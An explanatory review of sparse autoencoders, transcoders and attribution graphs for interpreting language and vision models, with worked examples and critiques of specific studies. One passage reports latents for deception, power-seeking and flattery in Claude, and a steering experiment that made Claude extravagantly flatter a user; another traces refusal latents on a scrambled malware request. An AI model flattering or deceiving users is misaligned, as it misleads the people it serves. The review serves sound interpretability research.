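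A latent for errors in code passed a wider range of tests. It is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers gave Claude correct code and raised the latent to three times its maximum, Claude predicted an error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the latent to a large negative value, Claude predicted the result the code would have given without the bug.

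Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that lacks its own latent, because other latents can represent it in combination. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

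Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, power-seeking, flattery and security flaws in code. Increasing the flattery latent's activation made Claude extravagantly praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". The researchers warned against concluding much from the existence of such latents, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

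Gao and colleagues followed in June 2024 with a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Their published examples include latents for phrases about human flaws, for price increases and for rhetorical questions. This dictionary was also incomplete, and part of what such dictionaries miss has structure and is not just noise.

### Open dictionaries and newer models

Claude and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers could look at examples but not run their own experiments on the models' activations. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) made such experiments possible. It provides JumpReLU dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model, with separate dictionaries for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Gemma Scope 2 (2025) covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders, which model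 what a layer computes. Other groups have released Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-Scope for Qwen3.

He and colleagues trained dictionaries on Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in the next three, and then gradually better with depth. Allowing more active latents also improved the predictions but had little effect on explained variance. High explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary preserves what the model needs to make its predictions. The researchers also used selected latents to steer Qwen3 models into refusing requests.

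### From latents to circuits

Templeton and colleagues went beyond listing latents and began to examine how Claude gets from a question to an answer. They gave it a prompt that asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, set each active latent to zero in turn, and measured how much this reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt instead asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as expected if they supply the state.

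These latents were hard to find by looking at which ones were most active. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation on the prompt and the California latent 97th. Attribution, a quick estimate of each latent's effect from gradients, worked better. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with three of the ten most active. But Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and a dictionary at one layer cannot show how the latents affect one another.

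In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries at many places in a model. Their method compares two prompts that call for different outputs, such as a singular and a plural verb. It uses gradients to estimate how much each latent contributes to the difference, keeps the latents with large contributions, and then estimates the connections between them. The resulting diagram also includes, as separate items, the parts of the activations that the dictionaries cannot reconstruct. The researchers applied the method to a classifier they had trained to distinguish professors from nurses. Every professor in the training biographies was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. Deleting the latents that a person judged to be about gender made it rely more on profession, without any new training data.

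### Why transcoders make connections easier to read

Connections between latents are hard to trace when an MLP block lies between them. For example, a neuron in the block might compute ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the values of two earlier latents. Raising p from 0 to 1 then raises the neuron's output by 1 if q is 1, but has no effect if q is 0. The strength of the connection from p therefore depends on q. A real latent may act through thousands of such neurons, so a connection measured on one prompt may not hold on another.

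Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this problem with transcoders. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output through a wider layer of sparse latents, whereas an SAE would reconstruct the input. In the example, it could learn one latent that is active only when p and q are both present. The nonlinear step then happens inside a latent that a person can examine, and the connections between latents become simple.

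To see why, let zᵢ be the value of a latent in an early layer and dᵢ the vector that it adds to the residual stream when its value is 1. Let eⱼ be the encoder weights with which latent j in a later layer reads the stream. The direct contribution of latent i to the pre-activation of latent j is then

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the input, but the second is fixed once the transcoders have been trained. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.4, latent i contributes 1.2 when its value is 3, 2.0 when its value is 5, and nothing when its value is 0. This calculation leaves out the scaling that transformers apply before each block, and the paths through attention, whose strength also depends on where the model attends.

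The fixed factors give a wiring diagram that is the same for every input, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that most of it is hard to interpret. Millions of latents read from and write to the same stream, so two latents that are never active together can still have a large dᵢ · eⱼ. For example, many of the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games were to unrelated latents. The researchers then multiplied each fixed weight by the average value of the earlier latent, counting inputs more heavily when the later latent was more active. This brought many more sensible connections to the top of the list, but it also hides cases where one latent always suppresses another, because the two are never active at the same time.

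### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A transformer may keep or strengthen the same information over many layers, and dictionaries trained separately on those layers then each need their own latent for it. Crosscoders, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2024, learn one set of latents for several layers, with a decoder for each layer. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once to find which latents the models share.

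Ameisen and colleagues combined this idea with transcoders. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction for the third layer, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ hold the latents of the first three layers and each D is a learned decoder. Training reduces the reconstruction error across all layers and penalises active latents. The researchers trained such dictionaries with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest Haiku dictionary used an average of 235 active latents per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%.

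Replacing all the MLP blocks with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder.

This match rate is too low for explaining individual answers, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add the reconstruction error back at every layer and fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds of the latents.

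An attribution graph shows this corrected version running on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. The strength of each connection is the earlier node's value times the weight between the two nodes on that prompt. A latent's pre-activation is the sum of the strengths of its incoming connections. A full graph can have millions of connections, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the output. Researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand.

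Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of a graph consists of latents rather than unexplained errors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from errors. The stricter replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens entirely through latents. Averaged over many prompts, cross-layer transcoders did better than a separate transcoder for each layer. The table instead shows individual example graphs made with dictionaries of 10 million latents. Both scores come from one prompt and the path lengths from another.

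| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | One transcoder per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ widely. Longer paths may explain this difference, because errors can enter at every step. If latents carry 80% of the influence at each step, they carry 64% of it over two steps and 41% over four.

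However, shorter paths may be misleading. On a prompt about capital cities, the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but if the model strengthens the signal step by step, the graph omits those steps.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the dictionary of 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have found the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

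In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activate others that promote names of capital cities. Both routes lead to latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku appears to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

After labelling and grouping the latents, the researchers tested this account on Haiku itself. They suppressed each group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and Austin groups but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

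They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the latents that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence that the intermediate step is real, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain why the answer changed to Sacramento. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

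Lindsey and colleagues explain that some effects on other latents are bound to agree with the graph because of how the interventions work. They therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's output.

More surprisingly, the same method showed that latents for possible rhymes can be active before Haiku begins the next line of a poem. After a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break. Suppressing them and activating a latent for "green" changed the likely final word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found such latents in about half of the poems they examined.

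Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computed the last digit and the rough size of 36 + 59 along separate paths, using intermediate latents for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. A latent for "the sum is 5" needs other latents to combine the numbers first. If it only added separate contributions from each number, it could not respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the pre-activations for the first two sums have the same total as those for the other two.

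When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the latents for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 this explanation would predict. There is good evidence for the separate paths, but this simple account of how they combine does not fully explain the results.

### What attribution graphs leave out

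Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since worked together to replicate and extend the method.

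One reason for the failures is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also doesn't show how Haiku picked out 1945.

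Error nodes leave another gap, because they affect other nodes but the graph doesn't explain what produced them. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph showed latents for refusal but not what had activated them. Graphs also omit inactive latents, although an answer may depend on one latent being suppressed by another, as in the circuit for unknown names.

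Individual latents can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became narrower as the dictionaries grew. Grouping latents by hand avoids this problem, but the resulting diagram then depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

The corrected version of the model can reproduce the original model's answer without computing it in the same way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over more layers, and errors in the size of the effects were worse for larger dictionaries. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects over a few layers than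 over a long chain of steps.

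## What have dictionaries revealed in vision models?

A sparse dictionary needs only activations, so researchers can train one on a vision model in the same way as on a language model. Working out what a latent means is harder. Each activation belongs to a patch of an image, so researchers collect the images on which the latent is most active and make heat maps by colouring each patch by the latent's value. But a patch of a bird's wing shows feathers, a colour and an edge, and a heat map doesn't reveal which of these the latent responds to. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) still describes identifying the visual meaning of sparse latents as a challenge.

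Most work on dictionaries in vision models uses CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, or DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Researchers can test an edit to a language model's activations by looking at how its next token changes. CLIP and DINOv2 output vectors, so researchers can't read the effect of an edit until they attach another model, such as a classifier, that turns the vectors into a decision.

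One alternative is to generate an image for each latent. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) trained an SAE on the 384 numbers that a small version of DINOv3 uses to summarise a whole image, which gave about 12,000 directions. For each direction, Jensen optimised the pixels of a new image until DINOv3's summary of it pointed the same way. Adding the direction for corn kernels to the one for triumphal arches produced a "kernel arch". These images are quick to interpret, but they tend to have oversaturated colours and duplicated objects. They also show what DINOv3 associates with a direction, which may differ from what activates the latent in photographs.

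### Clustering and factorisation

Vision researchers were extracting concepts from activations before they adopted SAEs. Some grouped the activations of image regions into clusters, and others factorised a large table of activations into a few recurring parts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, recast all of these methods as dictionary learning. If the rows of a matrix A are activations, each method looks for a matrix of codes Z and a matrix of atoms D that minimise

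‖A − ZD‖²

The methods differ only in the restrictions they place on Z and D. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, add sparse autoencoders to the list:

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each activation uses exactly one atom, with weight one |
| Principal component analysis | The atoms are at right angles |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Codes and atoms contain no negative numbers |
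| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the codes, and few latents are active at once |

The restriction determines what kind of concept a method can find. K-means assigns a patch of brown fur to a single cluster, so it can capture both "brown" and "fur" only if one cluster combines them. An SAE can use a separate latent for each. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the comparison to concept bottleneck models, which learn named concepts from labels, because their codes are non-negative too.

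SAEs also reconstruct activations better than matrix factorisation does. On DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured an explained variance of 89.5% for a TopK SAE, against 67.4% and 55.5% for two forms of matrix factorisation. Like most work on dictionaries, this comparison is based on the assumption that neurons are the wrong unit to interpret, but some researchers argue that the neurons of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, are already interpretable.

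### From blue feathers to a different bird

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested their interpretations by editing latents. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on 100 million patch activations from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model. Separately, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output to distinguish 200 bird species, and it reached 79.9% accuracy.

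One example starts with a photograph that the classifier correctly labels as a blue jay. A user selects the patches on the bird's wing. The software adds up the codes of those patches, picks the latents with the largest totals, and displays the images on which those latents are most active. For one latent, the images have similar blue colouring, which suggests that it represents blue feathers.

To test this, Stevens and colleagues lowered the latent's value, decoded the new code, and added back the part of the original activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The last step matters because otherwise the reconstruction error could change the prediction by itself. With the error restored, everything except the edited latent cancels, and the new activation is

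h′ = h + (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)aᵢ

where zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the old and new values of the latent and aᵢ is its atom. If the latent had the value 3 on a patch, setting it to zero subtracts 3aᵢ from that patch's activation and changes nothing else there.

After the edit, the classifier's answer changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing a latent for yellow feathers changed the answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing one for a dark necklace changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler. These changes are good evidence that the edits removed the intended traits. Merely damaging the activation could also change the prediction, but would be unlikely to produce a similar species that lacks the suppressed trait. However, these are chosen examples, and Stevens and colleagues give no overall success rate.

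They made similar edits to DINOv2, using a linear classifier that labels each patch of a scene. Suppressing a latent for sand on every patch changed the beach's label to "earth, ground" or "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. If suppressing the latent means setting it to zero, this precision is partly automatic, because patches where it was already inactive do not change.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a smaller experiment, on a classifier that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight latents that responded to recognisable parts, such as landing gear and cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches where it was most active. Blurring the patch and its neighbours changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for blurring a random region of the same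 size. Removing the latent itself across the whole image changed no predictions.

Blurring destroys everything in the region, whereas removing a latent leaves the region's other latents in place. The latents had therefore marked regions that the classifier used, but no single latent carried enough evidence to determine its answer. This is consistent with the bird examples, because two closely related birds may differ mainly in one colour. The examples were also selected differently. Stevens and colleagues published edits that worked, while Sharma selected latents for their appearance before measuring their effects.

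### What CLIP's captions may add

The same SAE method lets researchers compare vision models. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another CLIP latent responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The DINOv2 latent closest to the Brazilian one also responded to some of the same pictures, but in a large image collection it responded most strongly to lamps.

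Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to captions, which can connect images that look nothing alike. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of a few searches in one dictionary per model, and the models differ in other ways besides their use of captions. A concept without its own latent may also be represented by a combination of other latents, as Templeton and colleagues found in Claude.

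*Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, by Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), compares models more directly. Like a crosscoder, its method learns one set of latents with a decoder for each model, so the same latents have to reconstruct every model's activations. This favours latents for properties that all the models represent. A shared latent is evidence that the models contain the same information, though each may use it differently.

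### Scoring latents and steering a model that can talk

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents is too large to inspect by hand, so *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) proposes an automatic score for how similar a latent's images are. The method rescales the latent's values to run from 0 to 1 and uses DINOv2 to measure the similarity of every pair of images. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled values. If three images have the values 1, 0.5 and 0, only the pair made up of the first two has any weight, so the score is the similarity of those two images.

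To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The answers agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 55.7%, little better than chance, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

Pach and colleagues then trained SAEs on CLIP's summary of each image at several layers. The best original coordinate scored 0.01 at every layer. In BatchTopK dictionaries with no more latents than dimensions, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73, so sparsity helps even without a larger dictionary. With 64 times as many latents, the best score reached 1.00.

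These numbers make the improvement look larger than it is. The highest score tends to rise with the number of latents compared, and a latent that is active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The score also averages over all images, which puts the original coordinates at a disadvantage because they have some intermediate value on almost every image. The human study supports the score as a measure of similarity between images, but a high score doesn't show that the model uses the latent.

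Steering provides separate evidence that a model uses what a latent represents. CLIP's image encoder doesn't predict a next token, so Pach and colleagues tested steering in LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures by passing CLIP's patch activations to a language model. They inserted an SAE between CLIP and the language model and set one latent to a chosen value on every patch. This could make LLaVA's answers mention the latent's concept or leave it out, with the language model and the question unchanged. Unlike the bird edits, this procedure passes on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back its error, so the language model's input changes by more than the edit to the latent.

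### Archetypal dictionaries and the dispute over their stability

If two training runs on the same activations produce different dictionaries, it is unclear which latents to trust. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs on vision models four times with different random seeds, found the best pairing of atoms between runs, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on language models also differ between runs.

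Their remedy borrows from archetypal analysis, a method from the 1990s that describes data as mixtures of extreme examples. An archetypal SAE requires every atom to lie in the convex hull of the activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An ordinary atom can point anywhere, including in directions unlike any real activation. The dictionary of an archetypal SAE is

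D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are 32,000 representative activations, found by k-means clustering and then held fixed. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to one, so each row of WC is a weighted average of real examples. The optional term Λ lets atoms move a limited distance outside the convex hull of C, which makes reconstruction more accurate. On DINOv2, this relaxed version raised the stability score to 0.93 and explained almost as much variance as TopK (89.3% against 89.5%).

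Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the comparison was unfair. In the published implementation, W starts as the identity matrix and C is the same in every run, so all archetypal runs begin with the same dictionary, while the TopK runs begin with different random ones. The limit on Λ also restricts how far the archetypal runs can drift apart. Their dictionaries could therefore agree at the end only because they started out identical.

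To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means starting point. They used activations from DINOv2 on pictures of rabbits and from one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. The distances in the table are one minus the average similarity of paired atoms, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries.

| Design | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
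|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start alone made the dictionaries more similar than the archetypal SAE did, and it gave better reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random starts and found that the hull constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the distance between archetypal runs (on a slightly different measure) had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance between ordinary TopK runs was 0.17.

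Brzozowski and Chung also object to the similarity measure. If all activations share a large average component, all atoms near them point in roughly the same direction and look similar whatever they represent. Fel, Lubana and colleagues describe a preprocessing step that would remove this component, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

The objection to the shared start is convincing, because the original comparison cannot show that the hull constraint makes independent runs agree. It is less certain how far the new results generalise, since they come from one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with a single group of settings. They also do not address other possible benefits. In tests on collages of known objects, archetypal SAEs identified which objects were present with about 95% accuracy, against 81% for TopK on DINOv2. Each collage contained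 four objects from a set of 9 to 20, so a latent that never activated would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The archetypal advantage is large relative to that baseline.

### A dictionary of 32,000 visual concepts

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an archetypal SAE for a large study of DINOv2. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 atoms on 1.4 million images, and it explained more than 88% of the variance with an average of eight latents active per token. They then asked which latents matter for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth.

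For a linear classifier, they measured this by multiplying the latent's average value by the dot product of its atom and the classifier's weights, the same kind of product used for connections between transcoder latents.

For several animals, one of the three most important latents was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel, Wang and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. The latent stopped being active when the researchers masked the animal, so it depended on the animal even though its heat map suggests that the classifier relies on the background. This is possible because attention moves information between patches, and the activation for a patch of grass can carry information about a nearby rabbit. A heat map therefore shows where a latent is active but not necessarily which part of the image activates it, which masking can test.

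The 50 latents most important for outlining objects all followed edges and contours. To study depth, the researchers removed particular cues from test images and recorded which latents changed. They found three main groups of latents, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture, although some latents responded to a mixture. DINOv2 had learned these cues without any training on depth.

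Hundreds of other latents were active only on registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. These latents responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. Three latents that indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom were active throughout the dataset, so not everything in these activations is sparse.

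### Image tokens as mixtures of archetypes

The atoms also did not fit the usual picture of many directions at nearly right angles. Fel, Wang and colleagues found clusters of similar atoms, pairs of atoms pointing in opposite directions for opposites such as white and black shirts, and a dictionary concentrated in relatively few dimensions. This concentration may be largely due to the method. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the stable rank, which estimates how many dimensions the atoms effectively fill, was 5.9 for an archetypal dictionary and 141.6 for a TopK one.

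Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each drawn from its own group of archetypes. A patch of a rabbit might be

h = (0.8 rabbit + 0.2 cat) + (0.7 brown + 0.3 white)

where each word stands for a fixed vector and the weights in each bracket add up to one. In an ordinary sparse sum, the coefficient of "rabbit" can grow without limit. Here it cannot exceed one, so a concept is a location to approach and not a direction to follow indefinitely. That could explain why steering often stops working when researchers push it too far. The technical name is the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the mathematical operation of adding every point of one region to every point of another.

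The theoretical argument starts from attention. An attention head assigns non-negative weights that add up to one and outputs the weighted average of a set of vectors. The block adds the outputs of its heads, giving a sum of mixtures. But the hypothesis requires a fixed list of archetypes, and the vectors a head averages change from one image to the next. The argument also leaves out what the MLP blocks add.

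Fel, Wang and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary. In one test, ten archetypes per image reconstructed its tokens about as well as the SAE did. However, the archetypes were specific to each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images, and the tokens of a single image already lie close to a low-dimensional surface. In another test, the straight line between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is convex and so contains the whole line. The result and the hypothesis are compatible if the tokens draw on different groups of archetypes, or if real tokens fill only part of the region.

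Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer are not enough to identify the archetypes. For example, adding a vector to every animal archetype and subtracting it from every colour archetype leaves all the sums unchanged. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is not limited to such shifts, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

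## What would verify an explanation of a feature?

Researchers usually give a latent a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The label may mean only that the latent tends to be active when the bridge comes up, or it may mean that the model relies on the latent to write about the bridge. The second claim needs much more evidence.

### Six claims about one latent

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The table applies them to an imaginary latent labeled "this text is in French".

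| Level | Claim about the French latent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation contains some information about whether the text is French | A readout of the activation that beats a guess made without it |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of readout, such as a linear one, recovers the property to a stated accuracy | Accuracy of that readout on new text |
| 3. Identification | The latent's atom is the network's own direction for French | A match with a known direction, or proof that only one dictionary fits the activations |
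| 4. Substitution | The dictionary's reconstruction can stand in for the activation | Unchanged behaviour after the replacement |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the latent changes behaviour by the claimed route | Ablation or steering, with checks on the steps in between |
| 6. Faithfulness | The account predicts cases that nobody used to build it | Correct predictions about new inputs and interventions |

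Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. If 10% of texts are French, always guessing "not French" is right 90% of the time. A readout that is right 92% of the time shows that the activation contains some information about whether a text is French, but the readout could still miss four out of five French texts.

A readout can score perfectly on a test while using the wrong direction. If all the French texts in the test, and only those, have accented letters, a readout of a separate feature for accents scores equally well. Even when the direction is right, the reconstruction may be inadequate because the encoder may fail to activate the latent on French text. The reconstruction may also preserve the model's behaviour entirely through latents for individual French words, in which case removing the French latent changes nothing.

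Finally, an explanation that fits the cases that inspired it can still fail on a new one. For example, removing the latent might make the model continue French stories in English, as the label suggests, but the model might still produce French when an English prompt asks for a translation.

The levels are not a strict ladder. A steering experiment can succeed, for example, before anyone has identified the network's own direction.

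### How a language model describes a latent

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so researchers have language models do it. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, and Cunningham and colleagues adapted it to latents. They collected the 20 text fragments on which a latent was most active and had GPT-4 write a description based on five of them, with the latent's value on each token rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 used this description to predict the latent's value on every token of ten fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The correlation between the predicted and real values was a rough measure of the description's accuracy, because it was calculated from only 640 tokens per latent.

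Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed a cheaper procedure:

1. Run the model and its dictionary on 10 million tokens of text, and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model, together with other excerpts, and ask it to predict which of them activate the latent.
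4. Compare the predictions with the latent's real values.

In detection, the scoring model judges whole excerpts, while in fuzzing it judges whether the right tokens are marked. A description that names the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to use both. Each costs at most a fifth as much as predicting a value for every token. On 81 descriptions that people also rated, fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection.

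### Precision and coverage

A description can predict activity where the latent is inactive, which lowers precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), or miss text on which the latent is active, which lowers recall (the share of active cases that the description catches). Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the examples that activated the latent most strongly gave fewer false positives but missed many weaker activations. Using examples from the whole range of activation strengths improved recall but sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the same loss of recall in a multilingual setting, where the strongest examples often came from only one or a few languages.

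Scores from balanced tests, which use equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, can also hide poor precision. In these dictionaries, a typical latent is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of a million excerpts, and its description correctly classifies 80% of the active excerpts and 99% of the inactive ones. In a balanced test, about 99% of the positive predictions are right. On the full million, 80 positive predictions are right and about 10,000 are wrong, so precision is below 1%.

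Harder negative examples make the test more informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes excerpts on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar atom is active. Its protocol also uses excerpts from separate articles, and different language models, for writing the descriptions and for testing them.

Even a perfect description of when a latent is active doesn't establish that it is active whenever its concept is present. Shi and colleagues review an example of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S agreed fairly well with a linear probe (F1 of 0.81), but it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. Setting this second latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while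 setting any other latent to zero changed it by less than 0.5. Anyone using the first latent to detect S-words would therefore miss "short", even though the model uses the information that it begins with S. To find such gaps, researchers have to choose test texts that contain the concept, whether or not the latent is active on them.

Another useful check is to write new text that fits the description and run the model on it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website of latents, described as instructions for web development. Texts generated from this description did not activate the latent, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia described another latent as "third-person singular verbs", but that latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

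*SAGE* (2025) automates such checks with a language-model agent that writes test sentences and revises its description of a latent. For one latent in Gemma-2-2B, the agent found activity on code for locks in Python, C++ and Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door." The examples in both papers were chosen to demonstrate the advantages of the papers' own methods, so they show that plausible labels can be badly wrong, but not how often.

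### Patterns in random directions

The strongest examples can share a pattern even if the direction has no special role in the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this with sentences from four collections of text. For each coordinate of BERT's final layer, they selected the sentences with the highest values and asked annotators to look for patterns. They did the same for random directions and for randomly chosen sentences. Shi and colleagues give the results:

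| Source of the sentences | Share of sets in which annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values on 25 real coordinates | 80% |
| Highest values on 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 sets of random sentences | 14% |

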